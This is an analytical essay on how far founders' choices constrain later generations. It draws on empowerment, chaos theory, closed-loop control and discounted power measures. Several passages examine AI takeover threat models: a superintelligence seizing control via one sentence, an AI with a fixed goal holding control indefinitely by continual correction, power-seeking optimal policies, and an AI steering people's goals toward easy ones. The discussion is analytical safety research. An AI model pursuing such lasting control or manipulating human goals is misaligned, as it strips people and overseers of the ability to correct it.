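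Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, report a small example of this gap between what an agent does and what it can do. In their two-state world, an agent has much more control in one state than in the other. They trained an agent to respond as strongly as possible to what it observed. Measured by its actual behavior, the agent ended with no empowerment, although it could still have acted otherwise. Its actions followed entirely from its situation and so added no information.

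Abel and colleagues use the term plasticity for an agent's capacity to respond in this way to what it observes, and prove that one party's plasticity equals the other party's empowerment over it. The founders' influence works through their successors' own decisions, as plasticity, when the successors keep a constitution because they grew up valuing it, but bypasses those decisions when the successors cannot change the constitution. The founders' score can be the same in both cases, while the successors' empowerment, calculated from the state they inherit, differs. This difference does not show whether founders who shaped their successors' wishes left them free in a deeper sense.

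### Founding choices that widen later choice

A founding choice can also last because it gives later people more to choose from. In the block-world experiments of Salge and colleagues, an agent that can climb one block at a time acts to increase its own empowerment in a small world whose lower levels are earth. It digs out blocks and stacks them into staircases, and in a typical run its empowerment rises until about turn 700 of 1,000. If another climbing agent takes its place, the newcomer can use the staircases immediately. An agent that has only walked to the center of a maze leaves no such benefit to its successor. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, suggest that agents improving the world for themselves could jointly build something useful to all, as insects build a hive.

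The benefit depends on the successors having abilities similar to the builder's. In the same experiments, an agent that could fly and one that could not climb both had less empowerment than the climber in the world the climber left behind. Similarly, an institutional procedure that gives one generation many options could be of little use to a later generation with different abilities. The founders' long-lag score cannot show whether successors benefit, because a staircase that is still standing counts the same as a wall.

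Agents that act at the same time can also gain together. Shah and colleagues simulated two agents, each controlling one of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one agent was much stronger, it reached the upright position and held the other back. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. In another version, one agent worked to raise the other's empowerment, and the other could then stand upright even when it was too weak to do so on its own. These simulations looked 1.3 seconds ahead and included no successive generations, so they show only that the conflict is not inevitable.

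An amendable constitution is a political example. Suppose founders can entrench a federal or a unitary constitution, or adopt one that lets later generations switch between the two whenever they like. Under the amendable constitution, the society is equally likely to be federal or unitary a century later.

If the observer reads only the form of government, the founders' empowerment at that lag is 1 bit. They reach it only by always entrenching one form or the other, so founders who tried to maximize their influence over the form of government would never leave that choice to their successors. If they chose each of their three options equally often, their choice would carry only two-thirds of a bit, because an amendable charter has no lasting effect on which form the observer finds.

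If the observer also reads whether the constitution is amendable, and that feature lasts, the founders' three options lead to three distinguishable results. Their empowerment is then $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which they reach by choosing each option equally often. Their score rises even though one of the options that contributes to it leaves every later generation with one bit of its own. In that case, the power to amend has lasted. It resembles the key in an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), where two agents are locked in separate rooms and only one has the means to get out.

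Successors may also abolish the amendment procedure. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they do, and that nobody can restore it. The probability that it survives for 100 years is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. The founders' choice between an amendable and an entrenched charter then still carries 0.22 bits, because an observer who finds an amendable charter knows that the founders made it amendable. If the charter could switch in either direction at the same rate, only 0.013 bits would be left. To raise the probability of survival above 37 percent, the founders would have to make the amendment procedure itself unamendable, which takes one decision away from their successors to protect the others.

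## Influence without control in chaotic systems

In the earlier examples, the effect of the founders' choice faded because chance kept overwriting it. In a chaotic system, by contrast, any small difference they make at the start grows until it has changed the whole system, but this is useful only to someone who can predict where it will lead. A butterfly may alter next month's weather without controlling it, yet some ways of counting options would give the butterfly a very high score.

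### How far ahead anyone can predict

Chaos is different from randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that chaotic behavior is always deterministic, so a given state always leads to the same later history. The difficulty is that two nearly identical states lead to very different histories. If two copies of a system start a small distance $\delta_0$ apart, the distance after $t$ steps is on average

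$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

for as long as it stays small. The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. When it is negative, the two histories converge. When it is positive, they separate, and a bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic.

Now let $\delta_0$ be a forecaster's error in measuring the present state, and $\Delta$ the largest error she can tolerate in the forecast. The forecast fails at the time $T$ when $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$, which gives

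$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The measurement error appears only inside the logarithm. A thousandfold better measurement therefore adds $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, however long the forecast already was.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Fivefold growth means $\lambda$ is about 1.6 per bounce. A player who could measure a thousand times more finely than the width of an atom could predict about four more bounces.

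Weather is the most thoroughly measured example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews earlier estimates of how long a forecast can stay useful and adds a new one, shown in the last row of the table.

| Basis of the estimate | Limit in days |
|---|---|
| A 1966 global model whose errors doubled every 5 days | about 14 |
| Present forecasts with a tenth of their initial error, middle latitudes | about 15 |
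| Detailed models against slightly altered copies of themselves, middle latitudes | 17 |
| The same comparison, tropics | over 20 |
| Averages over many forecasts | about 23 |
| Starting states chosen with knowledge of the later weather | 27.5 to 33 |

For the last row, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until it reproduced the actual weather of the following 32 days as closely as possible. Forecasts from these states had practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. Some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. Four days ahead, the 14-day version of these adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent but a second model's by only 21 percent. The result is good evidence that the two-week limit is not a law of nature, but nobody can yet use the method to forecast because it requires knowing the future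 weather.

All these limits apply to large patterns. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to a measure of large-scale pressure, while forecasts of small-scale rainfall stay accurate for only a day or two.

Better measurement may extend forecasts by even less than the formula suggests. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what meteorologists call the "real" butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster because they begin in small eddies that change quickly. This happens in systems with both large and small motions. Suppose halving the error adds one day to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. Then even perfect measurement would add only two days in total. The formula has no such limit because it assumes a constant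 $\lambda$. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors affect the large patterns only weakly, so the matter is unsettled.

### How chaos enters empowerment

Tiomkin and colleagues connect Lyapunov exponents to empowerment for an agent whose pushes are weak. They begin with the path that the system would take if the agent did nothing. A small push $a_r$ at step $r$ displaces the state at a later step $s$ in proportion to its size, and the factor of proportion is

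$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = \nabla f(x_{s-1}) \cdots \nabla f(x_{r+1})\; g(x_r).$$

Here $g$ is how strongly the action moves the state at the moment of the push, and each $\nabla f$ is how much the system's own motion stretches or shrinks that displacement during one later step. With several variables, these factors are matrices. The sensitivity matrix lists the result for every pair of action and later state.

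If the noise follows a bell curve, the agent and its world then form a standard kind of channel. Its capacity in bits is

$$\mathcal{C} = \max_{\sigma} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + \rho_i \sigma_i),$$

where $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the system amplifies pushes in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the share of a fixed total effort that the agent spends on that direction. The best plan puts more effort where the amplification is greater.

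When the agent acts once and an observer reads the state much later, the amplification is a long product of $\nabla f$ factors, and its average growth rate per step is a Lyapunov exponent. Tiomkin and colleagues call these rates control Lyapunov exponents because they count only the directions in which the agent can push. They equal the ordinary Lyapunov exponents if the agent can push equally well in every direction. A society that can't disturb the storms on Jupiter gains no empowerment from them, though they may be chaotic.

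With a single variable, anyone can do the calculation by hand. Let

$$x_{k+1} = e^{\lambda} x_k + a_k + \eta_k,$$

where $\eta_k$ is a random disturbance, or process noise, with variance $N$. The founders push once, at the first step, with a push of variance $P$, and never act again. An observer reads the state after $n$ steps. By then the system has amplified the push by $e^{\lambda(n-1)}$, so the push contributes a variance of $Pe^{2\lambda(n-1)}$.

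Suppose first that there are no disturbances and the only noise is the observer's own reading error, with variance $M$. The capacity is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{M}e^{2\lambda(n-1)}\right).$$

Once the amplified push is much larger than the reading error, each further step adds $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits of empowerment, or one bit if differences double at every step. With yearly steps, a single push in the first year would then give about 99 bits after a century, enough to select one of roughly $6 \times 10^{29}$ outcomes.

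Process noise removes most of this. The system amplifies each disturbance just as it amplifies the push, as Tiomkin and colleagues point out for their own model. A disturbance in the first year has had as long to grow as the founders' push, and every later year adds another. The total variance from disturbances is $N(1 + e^{2\lambda} + \dots + e^{2\lambda(n-1)})$. As $n$ grows, the ratio of push to noise settles at $(P/N)(1 - e^{-2\lambda})$, and the capacity levels off near

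$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\left(1 - e^{-2\lambda}\right)\right).$$

The table gives the values in bits when differences double at every step, $P$ and $M$ are both 1, and $N$ is either zero or 0.01.

| Steps | Reading error only | Reading error and process noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 19.00 | 3.12 |

A disturbance with a hundredth of the push's variance stops the growth within ten steps. Uncertainty about the starting state does the same, because it also grows as fast as the push's effect.

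Even the level value can't last in a real system. The calculation treats every displacement as small, so it lets displacements grow without limit, but the states of a real system stay within some range. Once a displacement is as large as that range, histories that had separated start to overlap.

A point on a circle gives a simple example. Each year its distance from a fixed mark doubles, with complete turns discarded, and a random disturbance then moves it by about a thousandth of a turn. If the founders can give the point any push they like in the first year, its position can carry at most 7.9 bits of information about that push after one year, 3.7 after five, 0.7 after eight and 0.05 after nine. After ten years about a millionth of a bit remains, because the accumulated disturbances have made every position almost equally likely. The prediction formula gives the same time scale, since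 a thousandth of a turn, doubling every year, becomes a full turn in about ten years. In a noisy chaotic system, the influence of a single early push lasts roughly as long as the system can be predicted.

### Options that nobody can aim at

Without disturbances, the founders' push on the circle would keep its influence forever. An observer who could distinguish a thousand positions would measure about ten bits of influence at any lag, provided the founders could set their push finely enough. Calculations that leave out noise can therefore make a chaotic system appear to give the founders lasting freedom to choose its outcome.

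*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a paper from a research event called the Agency Challenge, argues that the number of reachable states can be high even when an agent can't control which one it reaches. In one example, an agent has a little energy to push three stars that orbit one another. Because the system is chaotic, tiny pushes can lead to a huge variety of distant futures, even if the agent has no idea which push leads where. Anyone could therefore raise the count by making the world more chaotic. In the paper's other example, every arrangement of a Rubik's cube is reachable, but a person who doesn't know how to solve the cube can't produce the one she wants.

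Empowerment deals with only part of this objection. It falls when disturbances scramble the effects of the agent's pushes, as on the circle, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent knows which action leads to which outcome. The Rubik's cube has no disturbances, so a beginner and a champion both have about 65 bits, and the delegates whose votes were always reversed had a full bit whether or not they knew about the reversal. To aim the three stars, an agent would have to calculate their orbits to absurd precision. A society might have thousands of reachable constitutions in this sense and no idea which reform leads to which.

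The paper's fix is to measure how well the agent can achieve a chosen goal. The goal is represented by a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, so the agent still gets most of the credit for an outcome close to the best one. The agent's score is the value it can expect to achieve when it tries to maximize that function. Since nobody knows what people will want later, the paper averages this score over many possible utility functions, weighting each by how likely people are to settle on it.

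Suppose the target is a particular half of the circle. Founders who know the starting point and the rule exactly succeed almost every time at five steps, 91 percent of the time at eight, 61 percent at nine and 50 percent at ten, which is no better than chance. Founders who don't know the rule can do no better than chance at any lag. The target score therefore separates the two groups, which capacity can't do.

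Weighting the targets also deals with trivial options, such as the astronomically many ways to arrange grains of sand in a desert. In the paper's box-pushing puzzle, a helper can move a box into a large room, where a person could later put it in eight places, or into a corridor, where there are two or three. The corridor contains the places the person wants, so a helper that just counted places would make the worse choice.

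The repair introduces two problems. First, someone must decide which utility functions count and how to weight them, and the paper doesn't specify who should. This gets much harder over centuries, because most of the people whose goals matter haven't been born. Second, an AI system that could influence people's later goals could also steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. One suggested safeguard is to limit how fast the weights can change, for instance to a certain number of bits a year.

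### Steering chaos by watching it

Founders who push once and then stop have to get everything right in advance, which engineers rarely try to do. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle, and that the controller can choose from many such cycles. A chaotic system keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen cycle, then applies a small correction each time it begins to drift away. The method doesn't require knowing the system's equations in advance. Ott and colleagues name the wait and the effect of noise as the main practical issues.

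Sensitivity to small changes can shorten the time it takes to bring a chaotic system to a chosen state. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how to find a small change that sends the system there quickly, and reports that the method still works with a little noise or a slightly wrong model. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992), Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues did this in a laboratory, moving a chaotic system from arbitrary starting states to arbitrary accessible ones.

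Spacecraft have since done something close to what is described as hopeless in the three-stars example. According to *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000), NASA used the sensitivity of a three-body system to send its ISEE-3 probe to a comet with small corrections that took little fuel. The online encyclopedia daviddarling.info describes that effort as trial and error, since the mathematics came later. NASA used the more developed method for Genesis, a probe that collected solar wind particles. Genesis lacked the fuel to fly straight home, so its controllers first sent it on a long detour beyond Earth's orbit. A small push can achieve a great deal in such a system if someone can wait and correct the course along the way.

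In open-loop control the agent fixes all its actions in advance, while in closed-loop control it chooses each action based on what it has observed. The n-step empowerment in the earlier sections is open-loop. Closed-loop empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose input is a rule for choosing actions from observations and whose output is the resulting state.

In the one-variable example with process noise, an agent that plans ten steps in advance typically misses its target by 59 units, compared with a typical founders' push of 1 unit. An agent that sees the state exactly and corrects it at every step typically misses by 0.1 units, because it cancels earlier disturbances before they can grow and only the latest one remains. If its observations are three steps old, it typically misses by 0.9 units.

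Slow observation is harmful because errors grow while the agent waits. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to make the same kinds of changes as the disturbances, and must make them within the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, before errors grow too large. When a system moves too fast for this, planning corrections ahead can help a little. For example, the method in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) calculates each correction one or more cycles before it is due.

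The agent also needs at least $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits of observation per step to keep track of the system, because uncertainty about the state grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ at every step and one bit of new information can at best halve it. The founders' influence seemed to grow at exactly this rate when there were no disturbances. A more sensitive system appears to offer more influence, but using that influence requires correspondingly more observation.

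The difference is largest on the circle. An open-loop plan for ten steps carries about a millionth of a bit, even if the last push is very strong, because moving a point by a fixed amount is useless when the point could be anywhere. An agent that observes the point every year can bring it to any chosen position within seven steps, with a typical error of a thousandth of a turn, using pushes of no more than a hundredth of a turn. Its closed-loop empowerment is about 7.9 bits at horizons of both ten and a hundred steps.

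Founders can't observe the century after their death, so their influence over it is open-loop, whereas their successors can observe and respond. Chaos can therefore erase the intended effects of one generation's actions while leaving each living generation with plenty of control over the near future. A founding act can escape this if it creates something that keeps correcting deviations, such as a court that strikes down every law that departs from the constitution. The founders then influence the distant future through the feedback loop they built, but only for as long as the court keeps enforcing the constitution.

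### Broad features and single events in history

None of these sources gives a Lyapunov exponent for a society, so we can't apply the prediction formula to one. AI Impacts reports that road traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically, provides some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people. It is more doubtful about financial markets, because chaos there is hard to distinguish from noise. It treats whether one person can have a lasting effect on history as the same question as whether societies are sensitive to their starting conditions, and historians disagree about the answer. Aeon's *Without chaos theory, social science will never understand the world* argues that events as minor as a travel plan and passing clouds redirected a world war. Such cases show sensitivity on particular occasions but don't establish a growth rate that would hold for centuries.

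Even if the details of history are chaotic, its broad features may be easier to predict, just as we can predict that summer will be warmer than winter without being able to forecast the weather for a day next year. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that the long-run statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems remain predictable after individual events become unpredictable. The two exceptions they name are non-stationary chaos, in which the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and multistable chaos, in which the system can settle into different patterns depending on where it starts. Society seems likely to have both, since industrialization changed what an ordinary decade looks like, and one country can stay democratic for generations while its neighbor stays autocratic.

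Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at wide intervals, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than models given all the variables, because their errors grew about eight times more slowly. They found a similar pattern in the published versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. Its forecasts stayed skillful for 9.3 days when the model advanced in 24-hour steps, but only for 2.0 days in one-hour steps. The coarse models had learned the average effect of the finer details without tracking them.

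This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe a society by a few slowly changing features, such as who may vote or who controls the army. But weather models are trained on about 40 years of global records in which similar patterns recur many times, while a society has only one history. These models also forecast unprecedented extremes poorly, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is part of the reason. A coarse model of political history might likewise do well in ordinary decades but fail in the unprecedented ones that matter most.

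A coarse description is useful for measuring empowerment because it ignores the countless details that chaos would otherwise add to the count. The empowerment that remains depends on whether the broad features are multistable. Suppose a society can settle into either of two lasting regimes, both with chaotic daily politics. A founding push that decides between the regimes can carry one bit for centuries, although its effect on the names of later ministers disappears within years. Founders far from the boundary between the regimes can know which one they are choosing. Close to the boundary, a tiny accident can decide the regime, so the founders may determine the next several centuries without being able to choose the outcome.

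### What chaos implies for a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson apply these limits to a superintelligence, which they define as a system with unlimited ability to think but bound by physical law. It could not measure the present perfectly, so it could not predict a chaotic system much beyond the point where its initial uncertainty had grown large. Because better measurement brings only logarithmic gains, they conclude that some skills have a low ceiling however intelligent the player. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this to dismiss stories in which an AI takes over the world by speaking one carefully chosen sentence that sets off a long chain of events, since the plan would depend at some point on something nobody could predict.

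The argument is strong against such a plan, which is open-loop, but weaker against a system that can keep acting. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that Heninger had shown that a table without a player is unpredictable, not how well anyone could play. Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, pointed out that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on unpredictable events. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument proves too much, because it would equally show that humans can't plan. It gives the example of a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system that fast vibration can hold upright.

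AI Impacts gives the example of the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. It also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a far more capable system. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less where chaos is strong, but thinks the conclusion about competition is probably wrong, because many things that humans predict badly are not inherently unpredictable.

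Chaos limits how far ahead an AI system could plan without new observations, but it sets no comparable limit on how long the system could stay in control. A human government that wants to keep a society on one course for centuries has to pass the task to successors, who may prefer a different course. An AI system that kept running with the same goal would not need successors, and could continue correcting small departures for as long as it could observe them in time.

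## Discounting as a gradual horizon

So far, every horizon has been a cut-off. With a horizon of 100 years, a constitution that a society can adopt in year 100 counts in full and one that it can adopt in year 101 counts for nothing, although hardly anyone would care about a one-year difference. The usual way to avoid this abrupt change is discounting, which steadily reduces an outcome's weight as its delay grows. Someone still has to choose the discount rate, and over centuries that choice can reverse a ranking just as the choice of a cut-off can.

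### How a discount factor sets a time scale

A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies an outcome's weight once for each step of delay, so an outcome $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Imagine an observer who, after each step, continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops for good. Counting the first step, she lasts

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

steps on average. This is the mean horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, but half the time she stops within the first 69, and 37% of the time she goes on past the hundredth.

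We can't interpret a discount factor without knowing the length of its time step. Raising a daily factor to the power of 365 gives the equivalent yearly factor.

| Daily factor | Mean horizon | Yearly factor | Weight after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.026 | about $10^{-159}$ |
| 0.999 | 2.7 years | 0.69 | about $10^{-16}$ |
| 0.9999 | 27 years | 0.96 | 0.026 |
| 0.99999 | 274 years | 0.996 | 0.69 |

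A discount factor of 0.99 per step may be high enough for a robot that acts many times a second. If each step is a day in the life of a society, the same factor gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few years.

A yearly rate $r$, where $\gamma = 1/(1+r)$, is easier to use over long periods. Suppose one society can reach one goal in 10 years and another can reach three goals, but only after 100 years. If each goal is weighted by its discount, the first society scores $\gamma^{10}$ and the second scores $3\gamma^{100}$. The scores are equal when $\gamma^{90} = 1/3$, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.2% a year.

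| Yearly rate | Mean horizon in years | Weight at 300 years | One goal in 10 years | Three goals in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34 | 0.00014 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 1.23% | 82 | 0.026 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.051 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2.71 |

A cut-off at 34 years would give the second society a score of zero, whereas a 3% discount rate gives it a small score. That difference doesn't help an analyst who only wants to know which society ranks higher. At 300 years, an outcome has more than 5,000 times as much weight at a 0.1% rate as at 3%, although both rates look small.

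### Discounted reachability

Krakovna and colleagues build the discount into reachability itself. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. A state that the agent never reaches counts as zero. When outcomes are certain, $R$ is just $\gamma$ raised to the length of the shortest path.

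When timing is uncertain, the formula averages the weights rather than the delays, so an uncertain delay gets more weight than a certain one with the same average. At 3% a year, a reform that is certain to take 100 years has a weight of 0.05. One that is equally likely to take 10 years or 190 also takes 100 years on average, but it has a weight of 0.37.

On the invented map, the delegates choose between a Republic, from which the society can reach five states, and a Junta, from which it can reach only three but reaches them sooner. The discounted reachability of all states adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3$ for the Republic and $1 + 2\gamma$ for the Junta. The two sums are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$, and below that the Junta ranks higher. If each step is a 25-year generation, a discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a rate of 2.8% a year. Delegates who used this measure to keep options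 open, and discounted at 3% a year, would therefore choose the Junta even though fewer states can be reached from it.

Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty called relative reachability instead of the plain sum. They compare the agent's new state with the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. For each possible state, they record how much less reachable it has become, count any gain as zero, and take the average. On the map, doing nothing means staying in the Convention. The penalty is then $(1 + \gamma^2 - 2\gamma^3)/6$ for founding the Republic and $(1+\gamma)/6$ for installing the Junta. The Junta's penalty is larger at every discount factor above zero, so the reversal disappears. The Junta's only advantage was quick access to the Dynasty and the Party, which doesn't reduce its penalty because only losses count.

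This is a strong reason to count losses separately when the discount rate is in doubt. But a founding act that opened many new states and closed off one trivial old one would then receive a penalty and no credit.

A second discount deals with harm that starts late. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, so a comparison made right after the action would miss the damage. They therefore let both situations run on with no further action, compare them at every later step, and discount each comparison by its delay. The penalty for a permanent loss that begins $k$ steps from now is then multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At 3% a year, a law that permanently closes off a state a century from now receives about a twentieth of the penalty for closing it off today.

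### POWER and patience

Reachability treats getting to a state as the whole of success. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a broader measure, which they call POWER: roughly, how well an agent could do, on average, across many goals it might have. Each goal is a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to every state. The agent's optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total of rewards that it can collect from state $s$, and

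$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, because the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. In a state the agent can never leave, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can settle in the better of two states, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in which the agent can either stay put or visit a second state that sends it straight back. There POWER is

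$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

which falls from 0.67 for an agent that looks only one step ahead to 0.58 for a perfectly patient one. The impatient agent cares only that it can get to the better state next, while the patient one also cares that it can be there only every other step.

POWER can be calculated the same way for the Republic and the Junta. From the Junta, the society can settle in the best of three states after one step, so the Junta's POWER is 0.75 whatever the discount. From the Republic, the society may have to pass through mediocre governments before reaching a good one, and the discount determines how much they lower the Republic's POWER.

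| Factor per step | Mean horizon in steps | Summed reachability: Republic | Junta | POWER: Republic | Junta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.17 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | unlimited | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The rankings from summed reachability and POWER reverse at different discount rates. POWER ranks the Republic higher only when the discount factor is above about 0.74 per step, which with 25-year steps means a rate below roughly 1.2% a year. At 2% a year, summed reachability would rank the Republic higher, while POWER would rank the Junta higher. An analyst therefore can't choose the rate and the measure independently.

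### Reading the state at a random time

Ji and colleagues bring the discount factor into empowerment. They replace the fixed reading after $n$ steps with a reading at a random time, which has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of falling at step $t$. This is called a geometric distribution, and it is the stopping rule of the observer described above. The definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0),$$

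where $S_+$ is the state at the random time and $Z$ labels a skill, their name for a whole way of responding to events. The maximum is over the available sets of skills, which makes this a closed-loop measure.

Suppose a society chooses between two outcomes that first appear after $L$ years and then last for ever. A random reading before year $L$ is the same whichever outcome the society chose, while any later reading shows which one it was. The empowerment is therefore exactly $\gamma^L$ bits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a choice that takes a century to show gives 0.05 bits of empowerment, whereas a cut-off would give either one bit or zero.

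Empowerment is a logarithm, so extra outcomes count for less than they do in a sum over goals. At a discount rate of 1.2%, a choice whose effects appear after 100 years must offer eight distinct outcomes (three bits) to match a yes-or-no choice whose effects appear after 10, whereas three goals were enough in the earlier example.

### When delay costs nothing

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a goal that takes ten thousand years counts almost as much as one that takes a day. A measure of options gives odd results when $\gamma$ is this close to 1, even though the setting may seem right for anyone who cares equally about all generations.

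Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, where all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 1% a year, two constitutions that a society can switch between within a year differ in POWER by at most 0.01. At $\gamma = 1$ the difference vanishes, which is the same flattening that long cut-offs produce.

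Suppose a society can hold its present state. At $\gamma = 1$, it can make any change tomorrow instead of today and still do everything that change allows, so no change leads to more POWER than holding does. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the POWER of the states they lead to, and by that standard holding is always among the most power-seeking actions. That is reasonable for one year, since without discounting a society loses nothing by waiting. But the comparison gives the same result every year, so the measure can't distinguish a society that is keeping its options for later from one that will never use them.

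Some people who want AI systems to aim at human empowerment see this limit as an advantage. They argue that almost any distant goal requires the same early steps, such as staying alive, learning, and gathering resources. The further ahead a person plans, the more of the plan these steps take up, so the best plans for different goals converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On this view, an AI system could serve people well without knowing what they ultimately want, because making them more powerful would be the right first step toward nearly any goal.

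Turner and colleagues show that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and that agents maximizing their average reward over an unlimited future tend to head for larger sets of possible final states. In one of their example worlds, an agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer the branch with fewer options as the one with more. So patience makes plans more alike. But "most" here means most of all mathematically possible reward functions, and people's goals are not a random sample of those. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown goal if the possible goals are spread evenly in all directions. If they lean in particular directions, a highly empowered state may provide no such ability.

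The more direct objection is that an AI system with $\gamma = 1$ would advise people to keep saving and never spend, however rich they became. Suppose a society's resources grow by 2% a year, and it can spend them at any time on something people value. Waiting another year multiplies the discounted benefit by $1.02\gamma$. The society should therefore spend at once if the discount rate is above 2%, but if the rate is below 2%, waiting another year is always better and there is no best time to spend.

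One reply is to set the discount rate to match people's impatience, or to have the system learn their short-term wishes directly and use empowerment only for the long term. Either could work, but both weaken the argument's appeal. More discounting makes plans for different goals converge less, and a system that learns short-term wishes is no longer independent of people's goals. I think the objection succeeds against the pure version of the argument, because plans for different goals are similar while people gather means but diverge when they start using them, and at $\gamma = 1$ that second stage can be postponed forever.

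### Separate discounts for goals and for power

So far, a single factor has determined both how much a delay reduces someone's ability to reach a goal and how much the distant future counts. Heitzig and Potham separate the two in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

The first factor, $\gamma_h$, applies to a person's goals. If a person has already attained a goal, their capability for it is 1. Otherwise it is $\gamma_h$ times the capability they expect to have one step later. Heitzig and Potham justify the discount by noting that goals can become irrelevant over time. The second factor, $\gamma_r$, applies to the AI system's concern for human power at different dates. If $P_t$ is the combined power of all humans at step $t$, in bits, the long-term total in the simplest case is

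$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_r^{\,t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}.$$

The positive parameter $\eta$ controls how strongly the system avoids periods of very low power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version, already uses both factors and includes discounting over time in its setup. The 2026 paper instead derives the form of the total from axioms.

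Over centuries, this separation would let an analyst judge each generation's power by what people can attain within a few decades, with a small $\gamma_h$, and still care about generations far in the future, with a $\gamma_r$ close to 1. A goal that nobody can reach for a century would add little to the power of people alive today but would add to the power of those who live shortly before it comes within reach.

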